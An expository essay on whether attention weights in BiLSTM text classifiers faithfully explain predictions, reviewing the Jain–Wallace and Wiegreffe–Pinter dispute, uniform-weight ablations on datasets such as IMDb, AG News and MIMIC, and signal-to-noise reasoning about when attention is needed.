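# Attention as Explanation in Text Classification: When Datasets Need Attention and When They Do Not

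## Attention weights, the test datasets and what counts as an explanation

Text classification is the task of giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or business or world affairs for a news article. Many neural networks for this task contain an attention layer, which gives every word of the input a non-negative number called its attention weight. The weights of one text sum to 1, and the network bases its answer on an average in which words with higher weights count for more. It is easy to display these weights as a heatmap, with higher-weighted words shaded darker. Researchers have often presented such heatmaps as explanations of the classifier's answer.

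People have argued since 2019 about whether this account is correct. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, listed more than two dozen later works on the question, and Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey that now includes papers from 2025, still describe it as a debate. The data are part of the problem, because on two standard news datasets a network that weights every word equally does about as well as one that learns its weights. The practice continues, and *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) applies the same kind of attention layer to video game reviews and credits it with improving interpretability.

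### From tokens to a label

Attention of this kind comes from machine translation. Earlier neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and their quality dropped sharply on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. Trained on English-French sentences of up to 50 words, their model scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable network without attention. They also plotted the weights, which made sense. For example, when the model produced the French word "zone", it put the weight on "Area", the last word of "European Economic Area".

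The classifier at the centre of the dispute is the one that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested. Software first cuts the text into $T$ tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and replaces each with an embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the word occurs. The embeddings then go through an encoder, usually a BiLSTM, short for bidirectional long short-term memory network. An LSTM moves through the text one token at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. A BiLSTM consists of two of them, one running left to right and the other right to left, and joins their summaries at each position:

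$$h_t = [\overrightarrow{h}_t \, ; \, \overleftarrow{h}_t]$$

The result $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$. It mostly reflects that token and its neighbours, but any word in the text can affect it.

Next comes the attention layer, which gives each hidden state a score:

$$e_t = c^\top \tanh(W h_t + b)$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ transform the hidden state, tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by the vector $c$ gives a single number. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $c$ together with the rest of the network.

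This is additive attention, and the name makes more sense in the version for two texts, where the tanh contains the sum of a term for the hidden state and a term for a query, such as the hidden state of a question about the text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives both formulas, and the single-text one has no query. The nearest substitute is $c$, which *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) treats as a fixed query for the most informative word. A sentiment classifier uses the same $c$ for every review, whereas a translation model's query changes with each word it produces.

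A softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(e_j)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. The model then takes the weighted sum of the hidden states and passes it to the classifier proper:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t \qquad\qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta^\top h_\alpha)$$

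Here $\theta$ is another learned vector, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. In a two-class task, $\hat{y}$ is the probability of the positive class. Under uniform attention, every $\alpha_t$ equals $1/T$, so $h_\alpha$ is the plain average of the hidden states. The rest of the model's design stays the same.

One rearrangement makes all of this much easier to think about. The step from $h_\alpha$ to the number inside $\sigma$ is linear, so, as Sun and Lu point out, that number is itself a weighted sum over tokens:

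$$\theta^\top h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta^\top h_t$$

Each token therefore affects the prediction through its evidence $s_t$, which can favour either class, and its weight $\alpha_t$, which determines how much that evidence counts. A heatmap displays only the weights.

### A three-word example

As a made-up example, the words in "a terrible film" could have attention scores of 0, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the evidence is 0.1 for "a", −3 for "terrible" and 0.1 for "film", the weighted sum is about −2.34, which the logistic function turns into a 9% probability that the review is positive. With equal weights, the sum is about −0.93 and the probability is 28%. Both models correctly classify the review as negative, but the one with learned attention does so with more confidence.

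If we replace "terrible" with "wonderful", keep the score of 2 and change the evidence to +3, the prediction flips. The heatmap looks the same, with one dark word in the middle, because attention weights have no sign. The weights also depend on the length of the text. In a 179-token review where every other token scores 0, the same score of 2 gives a weight of only 0.04.

The example oversimplifies by treating the evidence at "film" as coming from "film" alone, whereas a BiLSTM mixes information from different words before the attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate this with a vector at the word "movie" that is 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good". A heatmap would shade "movie" according to that vector's full weight, including the part due to "good".

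Sun and Lu analyzed the updates of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, and found that words which occur mostly under one label, such as "terrible", tend to end up with large attention scores. This depends on a scaling factor in their version of attention. If the factor is too large, words typical of positive texts and words typical of negative texts can get scores of opposite sign, and the weights then no longer track importance. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves a related result for a one-layer model, showing that after training, attention selects the tokens that correlate most with the labels. These results give some theoretical support to the intuition behind heatmaps. But that proof and Sun and Lu's main analysis both concern models that apply attention directly to the word embeddings, while most of the disputed results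 come from models with a BiLSTM in between.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drove the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a system that forecasts rain and explains its forecast by saying that the god of thunder is angry. Nobody would find this convincing, but if the system really did make its forecasts on that basis, the explanation would be faithful, and the system's designers would badly need to know about it.

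In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will act on it.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore doesn't test faithfulness. Someone who approves of a heatmap that shades "terrible" dark has confirmed only that it matches how a person would judge the review. Measuring whether explanations help people doesn't test faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting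 looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would contain no information about which words the model relied on.

They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation and the model diverge. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and give the hypothetical example of a method that is faithful for film-review sentiment but not for some question-answering task. If they are right, the answer depends partly on the dataset, and a general verdict on attention has little value.

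### Needed, used and explanatory

Arguments about attention as explanation tend to run together three questions, and most of the confusion goes away once they are apart.

Attention is *needed* on a dataset when a model trained with uniform attention does clearly worse than one with learned attention. This is a property of the dataset and the type of model, not of any individual prediction.

A trained model *uses* attention if changing the attention weights, with all else fixed, changes its predictions. In the three-word example, making the weights equal raises the probability of "positive" from 9% to 28%, and swapping the weights of "terrible" and "film" raises it to 44%. The label stays "negative" both times. So whether this model uses attention depends on whether "prediction" means the probability or the label, and published experiments differ on which they measure.

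Finally, the weights *explain* a prediction when they are a faithful report of what drove it.

A model may well use attention on a dataset it could have learned to classify without it, because the other layers adapt during training to the weights they are given. Vashishth and colleagues tested uniform attention in two ways. In some models they fixed the weights at $1/T$ from the start of training, and in others they substituted equal weights only after training. A model trained with uniform weights can learn hidden states that suit a plain average, while a model given them afterward has to cope with weights it never trained with.

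Showing that attention weights explain a prediction is harder than showing that the model uses them. Some degree of use is necessary, because if no change to the weights would alter a prediction, they can hardly have driven it. But use is not enough, because a weight has no sign and belongs to a hidden state that mixes several words. The fact that a dataset does not require attention does not rule out attention as an explanation there, since a model can rely on weights it could have done without. However, such a dataset is a poor place to look for general lessons about attention, whatever the results.

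### Measures of change and agreement

The experiments compare predictions with predictions, weights with weights, and rankings of words with other rankings. Each comparison has its own measure.

Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far apart two predictions are. It is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of predicted probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i} |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|$$

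The sum runs over the classes. For "a terrible film", learned attention gives probabilities of 0.09 for positive and 0.91 for negative, and uniform attention gives 0.28 and 0.72. Both differences are 0.19, so the TVD is 0.19. A TVD of 0 means the predictions are identical, and 1 means they disagree completely. TVD doesn't measure whether the predicted label changes. Moving the probability of positive from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the label with a TVD of only 0.02, while moving it from 0.99 to 0.60 gives a TVD of 0.39 without changing the label.

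For two sets of attention weights on the same text, the usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each set with the midpoint between them, $m = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, m), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

In the example, the JSD between the learned weights and uniform weights is about 0.11. Swapping the weights of "terrible" and "film" gives a JSD of about 0.29 from the learned weights. The maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which occurs when no token has weight in both sets, for example when one set puts all its weight on "terrible" and the other puts all its weight on "film".

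Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the words by importance. It is the number of word pairs that both orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means identical orderings, −1 means exact reversal, and values near 0 mean no relation. For example, if the attention weights for "a truly terrible film" give the order terrible, truly, film, a, and another measure gives terrible, film, truly, a, the orderings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one (truly and film), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

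Tau weights every pair of tokens equally, which is a problem for long texts. A 179-token review has 15,931 pairs. If only ten tokens matter, 89% of the pairs compare two tokens that don't, and their order may be little more than noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but doubt that it accounts for their results.

### The datasets

Much of the evidence comes from six single-text tasks that Jain and Wallace prepared. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reused them in *Attention is not not Explanation*, with the same training and test splits.

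| Dataset | Texts | Labels (negative / positive class) | Average length (tokens) | Test texts (negative / positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Single sentences | Negative / positive sentiment | 19 | 863 / 862 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | Negative / positive sentiment | 179 | 2,184 / 2,172 |
| AG News | News articles | World / business | 36 | 1,900 / 1,900 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Newsgroup posts | Baseball / hockey | 115 | 151 / 183 |
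| Diabetes (MIMIC) | Hospital discharge summaries | No diabetes code / diabetes code | 1,858 | 1,295 / 319 |
| Anemia (MIMIC) | Hospital discharge summaries | Acute / chronic anemia | 2,188 | 460 / 802 |

SST is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose sentences are rated from 1 to 5. Jain and Wallace dropped the neutral sentences and grouped the rest into two classes. MIMIC is a database of electronic health records, and its labels come from the diagnosis codes that hospitals file.

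Both news tasks use subsets of larger datasets. The AG corpus has almost half a million articles. Researchers commonly keep its four largest categories, and Jain and Wallace kept two of those. From the twenty categories in 20 Newsgroups, they kept baseball and hockey. Results on these subsets may not carry over to the four-way and twenty-way tasks. The number of classes also matters for whether attention explains a prediction. In a two-class task the model outputs one number, and Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that an average IMDb review has 179 attention weights feeding into it. With that much freedom, it would not be surprising if many different sets of weights produced the same output.

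The 20 Newsgroups task has 334 test posts, so a single post changes accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and small gaps between models mean little. In the Diabetes task, four in five summaries are negative, so a model that always answers "no" reaches 80% accuracy. Both papers therefore report the F1 score, which is 0 for such a model. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds.

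The two-text tasks use three other datasets. SNLI contains 570,000 pairs of English sentences, and the model classifies each pair by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the CNN dataset, the model fills a gap in a question with one of the anonymised names from a news article. The articles average 761 tokens. bAbI contains toy stories with a vocabulary of 40 words and questions that require the model to find one, two or three supporting sentences.

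### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce different predictions. With BiLSTM encoders, they found that neither held consistently, and they concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. They did report exceptions, chiefly that agreement was much better when the encoder processed each word on its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation and on the dataset. They accepted the evidence of weak agreement with other measures but rejected the inference from the existence of alternative weights, because attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They argued that a plausible explanation need not be the only one. They granted that there is reason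 to require this of a faithful explanation, but said that the alternative weights should then come from training a whole model, since overwriting the weights one text at a time cuts them off from the layers that computed them. In their conference talk, they set out three conditions for faithful explanation. First, attention should be necessary for good performance. The weights should also remain useful to a simpler model that ignores context, and models should be unable to vary their weights freely while giving similar predictions.

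## Training with equal weights to see what learned attention adds

The first of these conditions, that attention should be necessary for good performance, is the easiest to test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained two otherwise identical versions of the BiLSTM classifier on each of the six single-text tasks, one that learned its attention weights as usual and one that had uniform attention from the start of training. They used Jain and Wallace's training settings.

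| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | Gap | Extra errors with equal weights (estimate) | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 15 | 3,800 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 3 | 334 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 16 | 1,725 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 100 | 4,356 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 63 | 1,262 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | 44 | 1,614 |

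The F1 scores come from the paper. The error counts are estimates, because F1 alone does not determine the number of errors. Each estimate is $2P(1 - F_1)$, where $P$ is the number of positive texts in the test set. This formula is correct only if the model makes as many false positives as false negatives.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the small gaps in the first three rows somewhat surprising. They concluded that the two news datasets are not useful test cases for the debate and left them out of their later experiments. They called SST borderline but kept it. It is hard to see why from these numbers, since the gap on SST is only 0.001 larger than the gap on 20 Newsgroups. They later justified keeping SST by pointing out that the model learned similar attention weights when they retrained it from different random starting points. But this only shows that the weights are reproducible, and a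 model can consistently learn weights it doesn't need.

### Which gaps are larger than the noise

A gap can arise by chance because the test set contains a few more texts that suit one of the models, or because training, which starts from random numbers, goes better for one of them.

To judge whether a difference in errors could be due to chance in the test set, we only need the texts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these texts is equally likely to favor either one, and with $n$ of them the difference in errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. On 20 Newsgroups the difference is about three posts. Even if the models disagreed only on those three, all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance. So this result is no evidence that attention helps, and little evidence that it doesn't, because chance could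 easily hide a real advantage of two percentage points, or about seven of the 334 posts.

On IMDb, the noise would be greatest if the two models never made the same mistake. They would then disagree on about 950 reviews, which gives a standard deviation of 31 errors, and a difference of 100 errors is still more than three times that. In the same worst case, the difference is 3.9 standard deviations for Anemia and 2.4 for Diabetes. For AG News and SST, whether the difference exceeds the noise depends on how many mistakes the models share, which can't be determined from F1 scores.

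Luck in training is harder to judge because Wiegreffe and Pinter give a single score for each version, but two other sets of results offer clues. Jain and Wallace had already trained the model with learned attention on the same data, and their F1 scores were 0.88 on IMDb and 0.81 on SST, against 0.902 and 0.831 in the later paper. These differences of about 0.02 are nearly as large as the gap between learned and equal weights on IMDb and twice that gap on SST. In a separate experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models to copy the original model's predictions. Among the six SST copies whose attention weights stayed closest to the original's, F1 ranged from 0.816 to 0.828, again a wider range than the SST gap.

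On the two remaining tasks, both clinical, equal weights scored below both groups' results for learned attention. Of the six tasks, these two most clearly need learned attention, but the evidence is only one run per version. The results are also hard for others to check. Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, replicated part of Jain and Wallace's work but left out the clinical tasks because they could not get access to MIMIC.

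### Equal weights from the start, or only after training

Vashishth and colleagues ran a more informative version of the test on SST, IMDb, AG News and Yelp, a set of reviews whose rating the model has to predict. They used the classifier with a single attention layer over words and a hierarchical model, in which one attention layer combines words into sentences and another combines sentences into a document.

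Besides equal weights, they tried random and shuffled ones. They drew the random weights between 0 and 1 and rescaled them to sum to 1. The shuffled weights were the ones the model computed for each text, randomly reassigned among its tokens. They applied equal and random weights either in both training and use or only in use, after normal training. They shuffled weights only in use because their software could not train a model through the shuffling step. The table gives the accuracy of the models with learned weights and the change in percentage points for each alteration.

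| Weights | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, learned weights (accuracy, %) | 83.4 ± 0.5 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 96.4 ± 0.1 | 66.7 ± 0.1 |
| Equal in training and use | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Equal in use only | −0.8 | −6.3 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Random in training and use | −1.1 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Random in use only | −0.9 | −6.4 | −0.7 | −6.4 |
| Shuffled in use only | −1.7 | −5.1 | −0.9 | −7.8 |
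| Hierarchical, learned weights (accuracy, %) | 83.2 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 0.2 | 65.8 ± 0.1 |
| Equal in training and use | −1.0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Equal in use only | −0.8 | −6.5 | −1.5 | −8.0 |
| Random in training and use | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| Random in use only | −1.0 | −8.2 | −1.8 | −10.2 |
| Shuffled in use only | −1.8 | −5.1 | −0.7 | −10.7 |

On AG News, the single-layer model loses 0.1 points when trained with equal weights, and the hierarchical model gains 0.1. Wiegreffe and Pinter also report a gap of 0.004, so AG News is the best-supported case of a dataset that does not need attention.

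On IMDb, a single-layer model trained with equal weights loses 0.8 points of accuracy, about as much as the spread between runs. If the model trains normally and receives equal weights only afterward, it loses 6.3 points, and its error rate rises from 9.3% to 15.6%. The gap is larger for the hierarchical model, which gains 0.2 points when trained with equal weights but loses 6.5 when it receives them after training. So these models use attention on a task that barely needs it, if it needs it at all.

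The reason, as Vashishth and colleagues also suggest, is that the other layers adapt to the weights they train with. Suppose a negative review of 179 tokens contains ten strongly negative words, each with evidence of −3 and an attention weight of 0.08. The other 169 tokens share the remaining weight of 0.2, and each has evidence of +0.3. The weighted sum of the evidence is −2.34, which gives a 9% probability of "positive". If we make the weights equal, the 169 tokens outweigh the ten negative words, the sum rises to about 0.12, and the model labels the review positive.

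The stray positive evidence had so little weight during training that it did no harm, so training did little to remove it. If the model had been trained with equal weights, the same evidence would have caused errors from the start, and training would have pushed the filler tokens' evidence toward zero or made the evidence of the damning words much stronger.

The loss in use should be at least as large as the loss from training with equal weights, because overwriting a trained model's weights with $1/T$ turns it into a model with uniform attention. Training with equal weights from the start searches for the best model of that kind, so it should find one that does at least as well. So if a dataset needs attention, a model that learned its weights there must also use them. But a model can also use its learned weights on a dataset that doesn't need attention, as IMDb shows. SST is the only dataset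 in the table where the loss in use is the smaller of the two losses, and the difference there is 0.2 points with a spread of 0.5.

The drop in accuracy also understates how much a model uses its attention weights, because predictions that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. A loss of 6.3 points therefore means that at least 6.3% of the predicted labels changed, and probably more. Changes in probability that don't change the predicted label don't affect accuracy.

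Random weights give much the same results as equal weights in the single-layer model. This is unsurprising for long reviews, since a randomly weighted average of 179 hidden states is close to the plain average. But the hierarchical model on Yelp loses 3.0 points when trained with random weights and only 0.7 with equal ones, probably because a review has far fewer sentences than words, so the random weights on sentences do not even out.

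Equal weights both flatten the attention distribution and take weight away from the tokens that had most of it. Shuffling the weights is a useful check because it keeps the distribution just as uneven and changes only which token gets which weight. The single-layer model still loses 5.1 points on IMDb and 7.8 on Yelp, so its performance on these datasets depends on which tokens get the weight.

Vashishth and colleagues conclude from their table that altering attention does not affect text classification much, because the average loss over all datasets and both models is 3.9 points for equal weights at inference and 4.2 for shuffling. That is fair in comparison with their two-text tasks, where even training with equal weights loses more than 25 points. But the average combines losses of about one point on SST and AG News with losses of five to eleven on IMDb and Yelp. The error rate on IMDb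 rises by two thirds, which is not a small effect. They also report an average relative loss of 0.1% from training with equal weights, but the figures in their table give about 0.6%.

### A conflicting result on IMDb

Neely, Schouten and colleagues found no such gap on IMDb in *Order in the Court* (2021) or *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022). They used the same BiLSTM design and trained each version three times from different random starting points. Mean accuracy on IMDb was 0.874 ± 0.011 with equal weights and 0.872 ± 0.014 with learned weights. On SST, it was 0.823 ± 0.008 with equal weights and 0.826 ± 0.011 with learned weights.

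In all three papers, learned attention is slightly ahead on SST, by 0.3 to 1.0 points, so a small real advantage is plausible even though no single experiment establishes it. The IMDb results are less consistent, with learned attention ahead by 2.3 points in one paper and 0.8 in another, but behind by 0.2 in the third.

One difference is that Neely and colleagues removed all reviews longer than 240 tokens to speed up the explanation methods they wanted to compare, which left about 78% of the dataset. This could well matter, because a few decisive words count for less in the plain average of a long review than of a short one. But if Wiegreffe and Pinter's entire gap came from these longer reviews, their 100 or so extra errors would all fall among roughly 960 reviews. Equal weights would then raise the error rate by about ten points on long reviews and not at all on the rest, which seems too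 abrupt a change.

The scores also count against this explanation. If long reviews hurt the model with equal weights, removing them should have raised its score, but the score was about the same in both papers, 0.879 and 0.874. (One is F1 and the other accuracy, but the two are close on a balanced dataset like IMDb.) The model with learned attention did worse without the long reviews, scoring 0.872 instead of 0.902. Removing them also shrank the training set from about 17,200 reviews to perhaps 13,400, which may have made good weights harder to learn. Scores broken down by review length, from models trained on the full dataset, would show whether length affects the difference between the two models.

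The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as elsewhere in the paper, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about one point. With so few runs, the data are compatible with a true advantage for learned attention of up to 2.7 points. The 0.8 points that Vashishth and colleagues found are well within that range, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2.3 points are near its edge. A reasonable guess is that learned attention improves IMDb scores by about a point, and that the single-run gap of 2.3 was partly luck.

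### From need to explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter drew a memorable conclusion from their ablation: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Their argument, spelled out, goes like this:

1. On some datasets, a model with equal weights does as well as one with learned weights.
2. When that is so, the model with learned weights is not really using its attention layer.
3. Weights that a model does not use cannot explain its predictions.
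4. So on those datasets, attention weights do not explain the predictions.

The third claim is hard to dispute. In Neely and Schouten's words, the weights of an unused mechanism "have no derivable meaning". The first claim is true of AG News, at least for overall scores, and may be true of 20 Newsgroups.

The second claim mistakenly treats a comparison between two models as a fact about one of them. Neely and colleagues raise this objection in an appendix, arguing that a BiLSTM may solve the task differently without attention, so equal performance does not rule out that attention weights are informative when present. The IMDb results support this. The hierarchical model lost no accuracy when trained with equal weights, but the one that had learned its weights lost 6.5 points without them.

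Equal overall scores can also hide differences between individual texts. Two models that each classify 96% of AG News articles correctly may make different mistakes. Learned attention could be essential for a few hundred articles in which one word determines the category, and slightly harmful for a similar number of others. An explanation concerns a single prediction, so an average over 3,800 predictions provides little information about whether attention matters for any one of them.

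The encoder in this classifier computes its hidden states before the attention layer acts, so we can overwrite the attention weights and leave every hidden state and every later parameter unchanged. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that could cast doubt on the use-only results too. They argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can intervene on attention in a neural network while holding everything else constant. Taken literally, this seems wrong for the classifier here.

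The argument is stronger as a point about training. The final layer was trained on averages made with learned weights, and a plain average may be unlike any of those inputs. Some of the 6.3 points may therefore reflect unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information about which words matter. This limits what the test can show about explanation, but the claim that the model ignores its weights still fails, because changing the weights would not affect a model that ignored them.

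Vashishth and colleagues reach Wiegreffe and Pinter's conclusion with a different argument and extend it to all single-text tasks. They point out that without a second text to serve as a query, the attention layer has the same form as a gate, a network component that multiplies each part of its input by a number computed from that input. They infer that the weights are not really attention and do not reflect the reasoning behind the prediction.

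The comparison with a gate is reasonable, although ordinary gates open and close independently, while attention weights must sum to 1 and so compete with one another. But calling the weights gates doesn't settle whether they are faithful. If a gate blocks most of a review and lets ten words through, the choice of those words is surely part of why the model answered as it did.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction, for 100 IMDb reviews with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. People said yes for 84% of the original heatmaps and 12% of the shuffled ones, while the share of correct predictions only fell from 91% to 84%. They take this as further evidence that the weights do not explain the model's predictions. The result mainly shows that people can find heatmaps plausible on a dataset with little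 need for attention. We can't tell what drove the original predictions from the fact that most of them stayed the same after shuffling.

So only a weaker version of the slogan holds. When a model with learned attention clearly beats one with equal weights, the learned weights contain something the model could not easily get by averaging. This doesn't show that any particular heatmap is faithful, but it is a reason to take the weights seriously. On AG News, a high score is no evidence that the learned weights are any good, since the model would have scored just as high with equal weights. Anyone who wants to present them as an explanation needs other evidence.

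Wiegreffe and Pinter were still right to set the news datasets aside, because they wanted general lessons about attention. Bastings and Filippova similarly warn that findings from text classification may not carry over to tasks where attention is crucial. Conversely, we can learn little about a news classifier from a good result on hospital records or translation, and someone looking at a news classifier's heatmap still needs to know whether to believe it.

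Neely and Schouten suggest asking how much a model depends on its attention, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. They propose plotting, for many datasets, the performance lost by disabling attention against the performance of the best adversarial model, which gives similar predictions with very different attention weights. If attention explains more where models depend on it more, adversarial models should do worse as the loss grows. The IMDb results suggest measuring the loss both by training with equal weights and by imposing them after training, because a dataset can rank low on the first measure and high on the second.

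## Why some labels survive averaging and others do not

Training with equal weights barely lowers performance on AG News but lowers F1 by about 0.07 on Diabetes. One difference between these datasets is how much of each text bears on the label. Most of a business story is about business, whereas a handful of the nearly 2,000 tokens in a discharge summary may settle whether the patient has diabetes. Averaging dilutes evidence that only a few words carry, so the need for attention should depend on how many words carry the label and how many others surround them. It should also depend on whether the evidence within a text conflicts and whether the model has to interpret words in combination.

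### The arithmetic of averaging

As an illustration, suppose that $k$ of a text's $T$ tokens carry evidence of strength $s$ for the correct class, and that every token also carries random evidence with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. In a plain average the useful evidence comes to $ks/T$. The random evidence partly cancels out and leaves a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

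$$\frac{ks/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{T}} \cdot \frac{s}{\sigma}$$

Perfect attention would spread its weight evenly over the $k$ useful tokens and give none to the rest. The signal would then be $s$, the noise $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, and their ratio $\sqrt{k}\,(s/\sigma)$. This ratio is $\sqrt{T/k}$ times the ratio under averaging, so the advantage of attention depends on the share of the text that carries the label.

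The table uses $s = 4\sigma$ and made-up values of $k$. The error rates assume normally distributed noise and a classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the average.

| Imagined text | $T$ | $k$ | Ratio, plain average | Errors | Ratio, perfect selection | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News item | 36 | 9 | 6.0 | under 0.01% | 12.0 | under 0.01% |
| One-sided review | 179 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.1% | 12.6 | under 0.01% |
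| Mixed review (10 words for, 8 against) | 179 | 18 | 0.6 | 27% | 1.9 | 3% |
| Sentence with one telling word | 19 | 1 | 0.9 | 18% | 4.0 | under 0.01% |
| Discharge summary | 1,858 | 3 | 0.28 | 39% | 6.9 | under 0.01% |

Selection doubles the ratio for the news item, but the plain average already makes almost no errors, so selection can barely improve accuracy. Real classifiers still misclassify about 4% of AG News articles. If the arithmetic is roughly right, most of those errors have some other cause, such as articles that belong to both categories, and better weights would not fix them.

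The news item's label survives averaging because its evidence is redundant. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) describes the same redundancy in Yahoo Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic. A question about sports may contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify it. The discharge summary has only three useful words, and their signal is lost when they are averaged with 1,855 others.

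The mixed review has more opinion words than the one-sided one, but they nearly cancel, leaving a net surplus of two. Selecting all 18 opinion words removes the filler and cuts the error rate from 27% to 3%. To reduce errors further, attention would have to give more weight to the words that express the reviewer's overall verdict, and it can't identify those without context.

The example sentence shows that averaging can obscure the label even in a short text. Only one of its 19 words indicates the label, though that is a larger share than three in 1,858.

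These figures overstate the danger of averaging, because a model trained with equal weights can learn to make filler words contribute almost nothing to its prediction. How well it learns this depends on the amount of training data, which again puts the discharge summaries at a disadvantage. Wiegreffe and Pinter had 7,734 training texts for Diabetes and 60,000 for AG News.

Perfect selection is also an idealization, since attention has to find the useful words. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) worked out what this requires in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, where positive examples contain a weak signal in a few tokens at random positions and negative examples are pure noise. They proved that the best error rate of an averaging classifier depends on the same ratio as above, so with a fixed number of useful tokens, the signal has to grow like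 $\sqrt{T}$ to stay detectable. An attention classifier can reach zero error in the limit of long texts if $s/\sigma$ stays above $\sqrt{2 \ln T}$ by some fixed proportion. That threshold is roughly the largest value that $T$ random noise terms will produce, so a stronger signal exceeds all of them. At 1,858 tokens, $\sqrt{T}$ is 43 and $\sqrt{2 \ln T}$ is 3.9. The limit is not exact for a text of this length, but it suggests that $s = 4\sigma$ would be barely enough for attention to find the three words.

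Barnfield and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a function that scales each token independently, and the requirement went back up to $\sqrt{T}$. In this setting, attention is effective because tokens compete with each other, which matters for the argument by Vashishth and colleagues that attention over a single text is only a gate. However, the independent function has no threshold that training can adjust, so about half of the noise tokens get through. LSTM gates do have such a threshold and might do better.

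### How training finds the words

Attention starts out with little idea of which words matter, and learns it from the errors of the model it belongs to. If $z = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$ is the weighted sum of the evidence, the effect of raising one token's attention score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t (s_t - z)$$

Raising a score thus moves the sum toward that token's evidence. In "a terrible film" with equal weights, $z$ is −0.93 and the evidence of "terrible" is −3, so the derivative of $z$ with respect to its score is −0.69. The derivative for each of the other two words is +0.34. Because the review is negative, training lowers $z$ by raising the score of "terrible" and lowering the other two scores.

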